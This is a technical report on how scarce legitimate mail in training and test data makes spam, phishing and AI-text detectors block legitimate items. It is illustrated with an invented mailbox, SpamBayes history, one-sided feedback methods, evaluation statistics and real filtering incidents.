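Penalizing lost ham more heavily may not be enough to protect it. In Weiss's example, mistakes on the rare class count three times as much as mistakes on the common one. A region with ten common and four rare examples then gets the rare label, because 4 × 3 is more than 10. This calculation gives the right answer only if the counts reflect the mix of classes in the data the classifier will be used on.

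Suppose that in the invented mailbox, losing a ham message is ten times as bad as missing a spam message (λ = 10), and the filter must treat all second-language mail alike. The training set contains 100 spam and 5 ham messages in that language. If it had the same mix of ham as the inbox, it would contain 250 of those ham messages instead of 5.

| | Cost of blocking them all | Cost of delivering them all | Cheaper choice |
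|---|---|---|---|
| Training set: 100 spam, 5 ham | 5 × 10 = 50 | 100 | Block |
| Inbox mix: 100 spam, 250 ham | 250 × 10 = 2,500 | 100 | Deliver |

The developer stated the owner's preferences correctly and the training program minimised the cost correctly, but the resulting rule still has 25 times the cost of the alternative when applied to the inbox.

If λ stays the same, delivering second-language mail has the lower expected loss in training only if the sample has more than ten second-language ham messages, and 5,000 ham messages from the proxy have about a 1.4 percent chance of including that many. Raising λ above 20 would also give delivery the lower expected loss in training. In the inbox, delivery has the lower expected loss whenever λ is above 0.4. With λ = 999, the filter would correctly deliver second-language mail, but it would also deliver every other message with a spam probability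 below 0.999.

### Words that ham has rarely contained

SpamBayes scores each word by comparing the share of spam that contains it, a, with the share of ham that contains it, b:

p = a/(a + b).

Because a and b are shares, the sizes of the two classes cancel, so in theory the ratio of ham to spam in training should not matter. But Peters (2004) reports in *Some details that could be better* that results on several collections got worse as the imbalance grew.

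Peters (2002), in *Testers needed with unbalanced spam::ham training data*, discusses one such test by a user. In cross-validation on 200 ham and 2,000 spam messages, SpamBayes blocked 15 ham messages (7.5 percent) and missed one spam message. With 2,000 ham and 200 spam, it blocked no ham and missed 10 spam messages (5 percent). Both times, most of the errors were in the scarce class. Since the class sizes cancel, these errors probably came from poor estimates of how often words occur in that class.

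An example in Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, shows how unstable these estimates can be. Peters made spam the scarce class, so the example is reversed here. A filter has seen 30,000 spam and 100 ham messages, and the word "fudge" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and none of the ham. Then p = 1. Letting one word settle the matter would be rash, so SpamBayes averages p with 0.5, giving 0.5 a weight of 0.45 and p a weight equal to the number of messages containing the word:

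(0.45 × 0.5 + 100 × 1)/(0.45 + 100) = 0.998.

If one ham message had also contained "fudge", b would be 1 percent and a only 0.33 percent, so p would be 0.25 and the average 0.251. That one message out of 30,100 would turn evidence of 445 to 1 for spam into evidence of 3 to 1 for ham.

The averaging offers little protection because it counts all the messages that contain the word, and nearly all of those are spam. *training WAS* (Peters, 2003) compares the filter to a person who must tell French transcripts from Russian ones without knowing either language, after seeing 100 French transcripts and one Russian. The phrase "bon mot" occurred in 90 of the French transcripts and not in the Russian one. This is good evidence that the phrase is common in French transcripts, but little evidence of how often it occurs in Russian ones. Even if half of all Russian transcripts contained the phrase, a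 single transcript would have a 50% chance of lacking it.

The mailbox has the same problem with its five second-language ham messages. Suppose 300 words of that language each occur in a fifth of the ham and a fifth of the spam, so none of them is evidence either way. Each has a 33 percent chance of being absent from all five ham messages, so about 100 of these neutral words will look like signs of spam.

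The SpamBayes developers tried reducing the weight of p in proportion to the imbalance. In the "fudge" example, the weight falls from 100 to 0.33 and the word's score from 0.998 to 0.71. In the user's test with scarce ham, this reduced blocked ham messages from 15 to 2 without any more missed spam. But it worked badly in daily use, because people who kept training the filter on the more common class saw almost no effect. Peters wrote in 2004 that the option had created worse problems than it solved and that the project had dropped it.

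A large imbalance does not always do noticeable harm. Popiel (2004), in *Another piece of anecdotal evidence*, trained SpamBayes on 204 ham and 10,994 spam messages and thought it worked well. His one reservation was that one or two mislabelled messages seemed to be letting spam through. At that ratio, one message filed as ham affects a word's score as much as 54 filed as spam. Popiel had received 4,694 ham messages over the same four months, so he could have trained on more.

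### Regions where training contains only spam

The extreme case is a filter trained on 1,000 spam messages and no legitimate ones. Peters points out that every word in its training data would look like spam, and no message could score below 50 percent. Adding one, two or three legitimate messages would hardly help, and he knew of no formula for how many are enough.

The same thing can happen to one part of a filter's vocabulary even when the training set as a whole is balanced. If every training message about parcel deliveries in the second language is spam, the filter has no evidence against treating all such messages as spam. Decision trees do something similar with combinations of features that no training message has. According to Weiss, most programs give these empty branches the most common label, which is spam if ham is scarce overall.

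Safeguards against overfitting can remove what little evidence there is. Weiss cites a calculation that, with two equally large classes, a rule must cover at least seven training examples to be significant at the 99 percent level. The probability that all seven would share a given label by chance is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8 percent, compared with 3 percent for five examples. A program that applied this test would discard a rule that correctly labelled the five second-language ham messages, and would then label them based on the surrounding spam. The test is still useful because the program cannot tell five unusual ham messages from five mislabelled spam messages.

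### How a working filter keeps ham scarce

The shortage of legitimate mail may persist once the filter is in use, because although the owner's real mail now passes through it, labels come back mainly for delivered messages. *CMU ML lunch* (2007), the notice of a talk by the computer scientist D. Sculley, describes this *one-sided feedback* as coming from a "potentially lazy user" who labels messages in the inbox but never those that the filter predicted to be spam. Not all of TREC's evaluations included this difficulty. In the immediate-feedback test described in Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (2006), the filter received the correct label for every message right after classifying it.

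The selection variable s is 1 only if the filter delivers the message. Delivery depends only on the input, so the labels are correct for the kinds of message the filter delivers. Coverage fails for the kinds it always blocks, because those messages are never labeled.

Suppose the mailbox's owner receives 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages a month, including 50 ham and 20 spam in the second language, and the filter follows the cost calculation and blocks all 70. Blocked messages don't get labels, so the training set still has 100 spam and 5 ham in that language, and retraining produces the same rule. The result is worse if the developer counts blocked messages as spam unless the owner objects. If the owner never objects, the training set after a year has 940 messages labeled spam and 5 labeled ham in that language, and delivering would be the better choice only if losing a ham message were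 more than 188 times as bad as missing a spam message.

A filter that lets some second-language ham through can recover. The original invented filter blocks 60 percent of it, so 20 of these messages reach the owner each month. After one month, the training data contains 25 of them instead of 5, and blocking the whole language is no longer worthwhile. However, the 20 are presumably the messages that looked least like spam, so the filter may learn little from them about the 30 it blocked.

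Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, argue that people who treat one-sided feedback as class imbalance overlook this problem. They study a "greedy" learner, which accepts whatever its current estimate favours and retrains on the labels it gets. In their example, one input makes up a tenth of the data and shares no features with the rest, so the other data don't help the learner judge it. Accepting this input is correct, but only by a small margin. If the estimate from n′ early examples is slightly too low, the learner rejects the input and never gets another label for it.

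For a linear model with random noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√n′. If the true value is 1/√n′ above the cutoff, the chance of falling into the trap is about 16 percent, and it rises toward 50 percent as the true value nears the cutoff. The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Jiang and colleagues note that this can happen when a population has two subgroups whose features overlap little, a description that fits mail in two languages reasonably well.

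Their remedy is to accept an input if its estimated value plus an allowance for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff. Inputs unlike any labelled example get a large allowance, which shrinks as labels arrive. A spam filter built this way would deliver unfamiliar second-language mail until it had enough labels to judge such mail. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the average loss halves when the number of rounds quadruples. For a learner that accepts everything for a while, trains once and then stops learning, halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds.

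### Apple tasting

The oldest approach to one-sided feedback is for the classifier to accept at random some cases it would otherwise reject. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that finds out the right answer only when it accepts an item, which for a spam filter means delivering the message. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the toy problem behind the name, in which a worker in a packing plant judges apples by their appearance and can check the judgement only by tasting them.

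Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert an ordinary learner to this setting. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2024) give the guarantee. Suppose that a learner with labels for every message would deliver at most D spam messages and block at most B ham messages, whatever the order of the mail. (In these papers the accepted class is positive, so they call a blocked ham message a false negative.) Over T messages, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

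D + 2√(T · B).

A simplified version of the method shows where the square root comes from. In this version, the filter delivers, with probability q, each message it would otherwise block. This adds at most qT delivered spam messages. The filter must see the labels of at most B ham messages it misclassifies before it stops making that mistake. It gets one label for every 1/q such messages on average, so it makes at most about B/q mistakes on ham. The sum qT + B/q is smallest when q = √(B/T), where it equals 2√(T · B).

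If D = 50, B = 25 and T = 10,000, the best q is 5 percent and the bound is 1,050 mistakes, compared with 75 for a filter that is given every label. Over a million messages the bound is 10,050 mistakes, so the bound on the error rate falls from about 10 percent to 1 percent. These figures count both kinds of mistake equally. If a lost ham message counts ten times as much as a delivered spam message, the best q for 10,000 messages rises to 16 percent.

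Few users would want that much extra spam. A recent variant, *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), lets the learner choose the order in which it classifies a fixed set of items. This might suit a backlog of mail, but not messages that need an immediate decision.

#### Sculley's experiments

Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) found that apple tasting may request more labels than a good filter needs. Sculley uses "positive" for the class that gets feedback. In email this is the delivered mail, so the positive class is ham, which is the negative class in this report.

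One-sided feedback can badly impair the perceptron, a learner that adds up word weights and changes them only after a mistake. The only mistakes that come back with labels are delivered spam messages. Under the update rules in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering* (Sculley, 2007), each of these messages raises the weights of its words, and nothing ever lowers a weight.

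A perceptron *with margins* also updates after a correct decision if the score was close to the boundary. Suppose all weights start at zero, each update changes them by 1, and the filter blocks messages that score above zero. Three messages arrive in order.

| Message | Perceptron | Perceptron with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ham: "invoice meeting" | Scores 0, delivered; no update | Scores 0, delivered; both words fall to −1 |
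| Spam: "invoice offer" | Scores 0, delivered; both words rise to 1 | Scores −1, delivered; "invoice" rises to 0, "offer" to 1 |
| Ham: "invoice meeting" | Scores 1, blocked; no label | Scores −1, delivered |

The ordinary perceptron will block "invoice meeting" from then on. The other filter learned from the first ham message, even though it had classified that message correctly.

Sculley found that margin-based learners with no special provision for one-sided feedback could do significantly better than apple tasting, even when the class that gets feedback was rare. Another successful method requests labels at random, but more often for uncertain cases. If a message's score is a distance d from the boundary, the method requests its label with probability b/(b + d). With b = 0.1, the probability is 50 percent at a distance of 0.1 and 9 percent at a distance of 1. The probability never reaches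 zero, so labels can still reveal errors on messages far from the boundary.

These results seem to conflict with the proof that greedy learners can fail permanently. However, Sculley observed that filters updated message by message tend to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones, which leaves time to correct them. He accepts that in theory a filter could be "never in doubt, but never correct" and get no labels. A filter that begins with 100 spam and 5 ham messages in a language is already close to that state, and messages in that language share few words with the mail that does get labeled. Relying on the margin alone is therefore risky for such a group.

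### Giving ham more influence in training

Developers can also change how the filter learns from the legitimate mail they have. Yih, Goodman and Hulten, in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, tried two such methods on mail from the Hotmail Feedback Loop. They trained on 765,000 messages from July to November 2005 and tested on 150,000 from December.

One method counts each ham message ten times. The computer scientist Charles Elkan had argued that this would hardly affect naive Bayes, since it does not change the word frequencies within each class. Yih and colleagues reply that real filters smooth those frequencies. If a training set has ten ham messages and the filter adds one to each count, a word found in no ham gets a frequency of 1/11 and a word found in one ham message gets 2/11, twice as much. When each ham message counts ten times, the frequencies become 1/101 and 11/101, an elevenfold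 difference. A spam message mislabelled as ham gains the same influence. In logistic regression, weighting also changes the angle of the boundary between the classes.

The other method trains two filters. The first scores all the training messages by cross-validation, and the developer discards those with low scores, which are the easy ham and the spam that a cautious filter would miss anyway. The second filter trains on the rest and classifies only messages to which the first gives high scores. In the first filter, words such as "unsubscribe" and "click" counted as signs of spam, perhaps because personal letters seldom contain them. They were less informative in the second, where more of the ham resembled spam.

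The table shows how much each method reduced missed spam at the same false positive rate.

| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Ham counted ten times | About 18% | About 10% |
| Two-stage training | About 18% | About 25% |
| Both | Slightly over 20% | Up to 40% |

Two-stage training alone worked better for naive Bayes at false positive rates below 6 percent. Most of the apparent false positives at rates of 3 percent or less were labelling errors, so the results are weak evidence of how very cautious filters perform.

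The experiment also had a very large sample of the mail that the filters would classify. In the invented mailbox, counting each ham message ten times repeats the cost calculation with λ = 10, and the filter would still block the second language. Two-stage training, with the cutoff that Yih and colleagues chose, would discard about four-fifths of the 5,000 ham messages. The five in the second language would probably remain, and their share of the ham would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, but the filter would still have only five examples of ham in that language.

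### Learning from a handful of examples

A classifier that uses a pretrained language model may need fewer training examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested *probes*, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as inputs, to see whether they could detect rare misbehaviour by AI systems. One of their test cases was spam detection, with spam as the rare, positive class.

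In one experiment, probes were trained on 1 to 10 spam messages from Enron-Spam, with either 1,750 legitimate messages or only as many legitimate messages as spam. For the five best types of probe, using 1,750 legitimate messages raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, and recall at a false positive rate of 1 percent by 9.3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam messages, the extra legitimate messages did not change the AUC and raised recall by only 1.5 points.

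By analogy, a developer with ten ham messages should keep all the available spam, although the study did not test this. SpamBayes users got the opposite advice, because Peters expected many of them to do better by training on less mail if that improved the balance. Differences between the methods may explain the conflicting advice. The linear probes gave the two classes equal total weight in training, and the language model had already learned what words mean, while SpamBayes learned about each word only from the user's mail.

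Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the examples this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real ones. With ten or twenty times as many examples, most probes performed worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Some of the generated messages were also very similar to one another.

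The study made the task easier by leaving out messages that the language model misclassified and by taking its few spam examples from the same collection as the test messages. When the researchers tested the probes on text-message spam, the extra ham raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. The results therefore support training with few examples of a class when those examples are representative, and the five second-language ham messages may not be.

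### What no resampling can supply

*Resampling* changes the balance of the training set by copying scarce examples, inventing variations on them or discarding common ones. This can have drawbacks. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) notes that copies make the rare class look "spikier" than it is, with too much weight on the few points that happen to be in the sample. SMOTE avoids exact copies by creating new points between existing ones.

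*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that predicted probabilities became less accurate the more heavily a developer oversampled the rare class. The label-shift formula corrected the error caused by discarding common examples but not the error caused by SMOTE, which also changes the make-up of the rare class. A filter that blocks mail above a cost-based threshold needs accurate probabilities, so training it on artificial legitimate mail could make its decisions worse even if it ranked messages better.

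Weiss's more basic objection is that copying "introduces no new data", which is equally true of weighting. Suppose second-language ham consists of ten equally common types, such as family letters, parcel notices and bank statements. Five random messages will include about four of the types on average. Copying each message fifty times gives the right amount of second-language ham, but about six types are still missing. Fifty different messages drawn at random from the owner's second-language ham would probably include all ten.

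## How a shortage of legitimate mail hides errors in testing

A developer will look for more second-language mail only after learning that it is missing. Developers usually test a classifier on held-out messages, but these come from the same proxy collection as the training messages, so they lack the same mail. In the invented mailbox, a test set of 1,000 ham messages contains one second-language message on average and has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

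The filter's false positive rate was about 0.25 percent on the proxy and 3.38 percent in the owner's inbox. The table breaks down both rates by kind of ham.

| Kind of ham | Blocked per 1,000 ham, proxy test | Blocked per 1,000 ham, inbox |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary mail | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| B: newsletters and receipts | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C: second language | 0.6 | 30.0 |
| Total | 2.55 | 33.8 |

Second-language ham makes up 89 percent of the blocked ham in the inbox but only 24 percent in the test. Of tests this size, 55 percent would contain no blocked second-language ham.

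Let pₖ and tₖ be the shares of kind k in the proxy's ham and the target's ham, and let eₖ be the share of that kind that the filter blocks. Then

true rate − measured rate = Σ (tₖ − pₖ) · eₖ,

which for the three kinds is −0.0001 + 0.0020 + 0.0294 = 0.0313. If the filter blocked every kind at the same rate, the gap would be zero whatever the mix. But a kind that is scarce in the proxy has a small pₖ, and it often has a large eₖ as well, because the filter had few examples to learn from. The same shortage thus causes the error and reduces its weight in the test.

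A developer who relies on the test can also choose the worse of two filters. Suppose a second filter blocks 0.15 percent of ordinary ham, 3 percent of newsletters and receipts, and 5 percent of second-language ham. Its false positive rate is 0.30 percent on the proxy and 0.82 percent in the inbox. A developer who compares the proxy scores will choose the first filter, which blocks four times as much of the owner's legitimate mail.

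A 2007 TREC task produced a similar pattern with real mail. Filters received correct labels for 30,388 messages, all belonging to one group of users, but had to classify everyone's mail. In *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, Sculley and Wachman report 1 − AUC for three versions of a support vector machine that differed mainly in how many recent messages they kept for retraining.

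| Messages kept | Mail of the labelled users | Everyone else's mail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0167% | 1.82% |
| 1,000 | 0.0190% | 1.75% |
| 5,000 | 0.0100% | 1.94% |

The filters misranked roughly 90 to 190 times as many pairs of spam and ham in the mail of the other users. The order of the three versions was also reversed, although this would happen by chance one time in six. A lack of labels doesn't explain the difference, because the filters' 1 − AUC was about 0.02 percent when they received labels for only the first 10,000 messages of everyone's mail. These figures don't show how much of the loss came from unfamiliar ham and how much from unfamiliar spam, but a developer who had tested only on the labelled users would have seen no sign of the loss.

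### What a test without errors proves

A small test sample can miss some errors by chance, even if it comes from the right inbox rather than a proxy.

Suppose a filter blocks each ham message with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it blocks none of n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a particular p makes this probability less than 5 percent, a test without errors is good evidence against that p. The largest rate that remains plausible therefore solves

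(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a filter makes no errors on n legitimate messages, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

With 1,000 ham messages and no errors, the limit is 0.3 percent. To support a claimed rate of at most 0.01 percent, a vendor would need about 30,000 ham messages without an error. A filter with a true rate of exactly 0.01 percent would pass that test only 5 percent of the time. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the vendor needs about 47,000 messages.

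In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam apply the exact version of this calculation to earlier studies. Sahami and colleagues' filter blocked none of the roughly 30 ham messages in its first test, which leaves error rates up to 9.5 percent possible. One version of the filter that Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested on Ling-Spam blocked none of 2,412 ham messages, which lowers the limit to 0.12 percent. But that version was meant for λ = 999, so the test cannot rule out an error rate that would be worse than delivering all the spam if half the mail is spam.

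The rule also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before the test. In a 2004 study by Zhang, Zhu and Yao, the best classifiers blocked none of SpamAssassin's 4,149 ham messages, which would give a limit of 0.07 percent. Cormack and Lynam advise caution because the researchers had adjusted the threshold on the same data, which effectively guaranteed a count of zero.

If a filter delivers all 20 second-language ham messages in a test, it may still block up to 14 percent of such mail. (The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of test messages of that kind, gives 15 percent.) With five messages the limit is 45 percent, and with one it is 95 percent. A developer would need about 20,000 ham messages from the proxy to get 20 in the second language.

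An error that is the only one of its kind in a test is also easy to dismiss. Sculley and Wachman saw the error curves of all their filters jump at a single message, a German stock tip in capital letters that the collection labels as ham. They concluded that the label was wrong, and for a stock tip in capitals they are probably right. But a developer whose filter blocked one genuine letter in German might mistakenly conclude that it was mislabeled too.

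### More of the wrong mail

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not the bias. The table shows typical results for the invented filter on proxy test sets of three sizes.

| Proxy ham tested | Ham blocked | 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.16% to 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 255 | 0.22% to 0.29% |

The interval narrows around 0.25 percent, while the rate in the owner's inbox is 3.38 percent. Even the widest interval excludes the true figure.

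The largest test contains evidence of the problem. About 100 of its ham messages are in the second language, and the filter blocks about 60 of them. A developer who counted errors separately for each language would notice this at once, but the overall error rate combines these messages with 99,900 others. Reweighting the test would correct the average but would reduce the effective sample size.

### Nine thousand legitimate messages in the order they arrived

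Cormack and Lynam avoided the proxy by testing filters on all the mail one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, a total of 9,038 ham and 40,048 spam messages. They presented the messages in their original order to eleven variants of six open-source filters, and gave the filter the correct label after each decision. The learning filters began with no training, so they learned only from that person's mail.

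| Filter | Ham blocked | False positive rate (95% interval) | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, with feedback | 6 | 0.07% (0.02–0.14) | 1.51% |
| Bogofilter | 7 | 0.08% (0.03–0.16) | 6.63% |
| SpamBayes | 15 | 0.17% (0.09–0.27) | 5.86% |
| SpamProbe | 31 | 0.34% (0.23–0.49) | 1.03% |
| DSPAM | 116 | 1.28% (1.06–1.54) | 1.98% |
| CRM114 | 295 | 3.26% (2.91–3.65) | 0.99% |

The test used nearly 50,000 messages, but the best filters' results on legitimate mail rest on six or seven errors. SpamAssassin and Bogofilter can't be ranked there because their confidence intervals almost coincide.

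Cormack and Lynam sorted the blocked ham into seven kinds and used a random sample of 352 ham messages to estimate how common each kind was.

| Kind of ham | Share of ham | SpamAssassin | Bogofilter | CRM114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal mail | 51% | 0 | 0 | 135 |
| Delivery notices from mail servers | 17% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| News services | 14% | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Mailing lists | 13% | 1 | 2 | 78 |
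| Transactions, such as receipts | 4% | 3 | 3 | 37 |
| First messages from strangers | 1% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Advertising from known companies | Under 1% | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The two best filters blocked none of about 4,600 personal messages, so by the rule of three their error rate on personal mail is probably below 0.07 percent. Each filter blocked three of roughly 360 transaction messages, or 0.8 percent, about ten times its overall rate. The figures are rough, but they agree with an earlier test by Holden, in which most of the blocked legitimate mail was welcome advertising, news clippings and mailing-list messages.

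Cormack and Lynam suggest that the lost messages may be the less important ones. This is doubtful for transactions, in which they include passwords and travel itineraries. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a filter is most likely to block a new service's mail soon after the user signs up, when the user is expecting it and may look for it.

Their results are also a proxy for results on anyone else's mail. Suppose 40 percent of another user's legitimate mail is transactions, and the other kinds keep the same proportions relative to one another. If Bogofilter blocked each kind at the same rate as before, its false positive rate would rise from 0.08 to about 0.36 percent.

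The best filters made their errors on ham early and blocked no ham in the second half of the test. That half contained roughly 4,000 ham messages, so their long-run error rate could still be nearly 0.08 percent. Cormack and Lynam accept that they would need a larger study to distinguish that rate from zero.

These intervals probably understate the true uncertainty, because errors are not independent, and errors that occur together provide less information than the same number of separate ones. When the owner himself used SpamAssassin during those months, he lost eight ham messages, three of which were automated messages from one source on one day.

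#### Proxy scores that err in both directions

Cormack and Lynam also recalculated the results of a filter called Filtron. Its makers trained it on PU3, a collection of disguised mail similar to PU1, and then ran it on one person's real mail for seven months.

| | Ham blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on PU3 | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Real mail (5,109 ham, 1,623 spam) | 1.0% | 10.7% |

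Here the proxy made the filter look worse on ham than it was, probably because the makers of the PU collections had removed most mail from regular correspondents, which is the easiest ham to recognise. A proxy underestimates false positives only if it lacks the ham that is hard for the filter to recognise.

Holden tested fourteen filters by cross-validation, first on SpamAssassin's public collection and then on a month of personal mail with 146 legitimate messages and more than 3,500 spam messages. SpamProbe blocked 6 of the 4,150 legitimate messages in the public collection (0.14 percent) and 10 of the 146 personal ones (6.8 percent). CRM114's rate rose from 1.2 to 18.5 percent. Four filters, including Bogofilter and SpamAssassin, blocked none of the 146, but with so few messages, their true rates could be as high as 2 percent. Holden retrained the filters on the personal mail, so SpamProbe's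 worse result may reflect how few legitimate messages it had to learn from as well as the difference in their content.

### Test sets with too many positives

A test set can contain every kind of ham in the right proportions and still mislead if the balance between the two classes is wrong. Precision, the share of blocked items that deserve it, depends on that balance. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, write it as

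precision = R · r / [R · r + FPR · (1 − r)],

where R is recall, FPR is the false positive rate and r is the share of positives. They study phishing websites, so the negatives are legitimate web pages. Several well-known detectors, among them Phishpedia and PhishAgent, were tested on sets in which half the pages were phishing. Dalton and colleagues consider this far too high and attribute most of the excellent results in the field to such proportions.

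The study tested four detectors on benchmarks with different shares of phishing. The table gives the precision of three of the detectors with the threshold set to catch 90 percent of the phishing pages. GTE is a language model fine-tuned on the study's training data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no further training.

| Share of phishing | GTE | Linear classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 90% | 94% |
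| 5% | 86% | 60% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The detectors are the same in every row. The first row implies a false positive rate of about 0.74 percent for GTE. At that rate, the formula gives 99 percent precision on a balanced test and 55 percent when one page in a hundred is phishing, close to the measured 54 percent.

Small balanced tests can greatly overstate a detector's precision. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of 1,000 phishing pages and flags none of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its measured precision is 100 percent, but by the rule of three its false positive rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. If 0.05 percent of the pages it meets in use are phishing, its precision there could be as low as 13 percent.

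Correcting the class proportions doesn't correct the mix of negatives. Suppose the invented filter looks for phishing instead of spam, catches 90 percent of it, and blocks legitimate mail at the same rates as before. On a balanced proxy test, its precision is 99.7 percent. A developer who knows that only 1 percent of the owner's mail is phishing can use the formula to lower the estimate to 78 percent. The actual precision is 21 percent, because the filter's false positive rate on the inbox is 3.38 percent.

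Dalton and colleagues took most of their legitimate pages from the browsing records of some six million users of a security product, but these pages did not cover all the brands that phishers imitate. To fill this gap, they searched for the real websites of 173 frequently imitated brands and added about 1,000 of their pages to the test. These are the legitimate pages that a phishing detector is most likely to mistake for phishing.

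For spam, a balanced test can instead understate precision, which is higher in an inbox where 80 percent of the mail is spam. But ham has little influence on accuracy in such an inbox. In Cormack and Lynam's data, the threshold that maximised SpamAssassin's accuracy would have cut its overall error rate from 1.24 to 0.69 percent but raised its false positive rate from 0.07 to 1.62 percent, blocking about 146 ham messages instead of 6. Cormack and Lynam therefore recommend measuring the error rates on ham and spam separately, then calculating precision from those rates and the share of spam in the mail that the filter will receive.

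### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have shown the same pattern of errors in use. They treat machine-written text as the positive class and human writing as the negative class, so a false positive means a person is wrongly suspected of using AI.

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on two sets of human essays. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that the detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders but flagged more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that one detector flagged almost 98 percent of the TOEFL essays. A developer whose human-written test essays all came from American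 schools would have found almost no errors.

The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning a language model could predict their words more easily. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and they flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. Word choice therefore affected the decision. But nobody retrained a detector with more non-native writing to see whether the errors would disappear, so a shortage of such writing in the training data is a plausible but unproven cause.

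Turnitin, which sells a detector, disputed how far the finding applied. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company replied that non-native writers had significantly more false positives only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper raises the possibility that detectors also misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

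In August 2026, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reported a much larger test, using 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from a commercial editing service, each in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. About 105,000 of them date from 2018 to 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have played much part, so the researchers counted every flag on these as a false positive. Across 13 detectors, the false positive rate on the originals ranged from 0.0 to 100 percent.

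The extreme results need careful interpretation because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 might still separate human from machine text at a higher threshold, but the study included no machine-written text to test this. It also left out commercial detectors.

The comparison between originals and edited versions says more about the cause, because the author and subject stay the same.

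| Detector | How it works | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Trained on labelled texts | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Trained on labelled texts | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | Trained on labelled texts | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Uses a language model's probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Uses a language model's probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |

If a shortage of non-native writing in the training data were the main cause, editing should have reduced the false positives. It clearly did for MAGE, so the explanation is plausible there. It does not fit Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which flagged more texts after editing and do not learn from labelled human writing. A shortage could affect them only through the choice of threshold or test data. Another table in the paper gives different sizes for some of these changes, but the same directions for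 these five detectors.

### Mail services that quarantined legitimate mail

Large mail providers have far more data than any public collection, but they still discover some cases of their filters blocking legitimate mail only after release. Microsoft's Exchange Online, which handles mail for organisations, had three such incidents in 2025 and early 2026.

For two days in April 2025, Microsoft's spam filter marked legitimate messages as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe's websites. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a machine learning model had misclassified the messages because they resembled those used in spam attacks. Because Microsoft's security software was also flagging links to Adobe documents as malicious, users uploaded more than a thousand of these files to ANY.RUN, a public service for analysing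 malware, which exposed confidential data from hundreds of companies. A shortage of legitimate Adobe mail in the training or test data is a plausible explanation for why the model confused such mail with spam, but Microsoft did not say that there was a shortage.

The next incident began on 25 April, when the service started to quarantine mail from Gmail accounts. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft again blamed a machine learning model and fixed the problem in early May. Hiroshima University's copy of Microsoft's status list, *M365 Service Status* (2025), shows it still unresolved on 1 May. An overall shortage of negatives is unlikely here, because Gmail is among the largest sources of legitimate mail that Microsoft receives. In a discussion on Microsoft's user forum, *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, one user found that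 the same message reached one recipient and was quarantined for another, and a reply said that Microsoft had reversed a change. This suggests a faulty update, although a test with more varied Gmail messages might have caught it before release.

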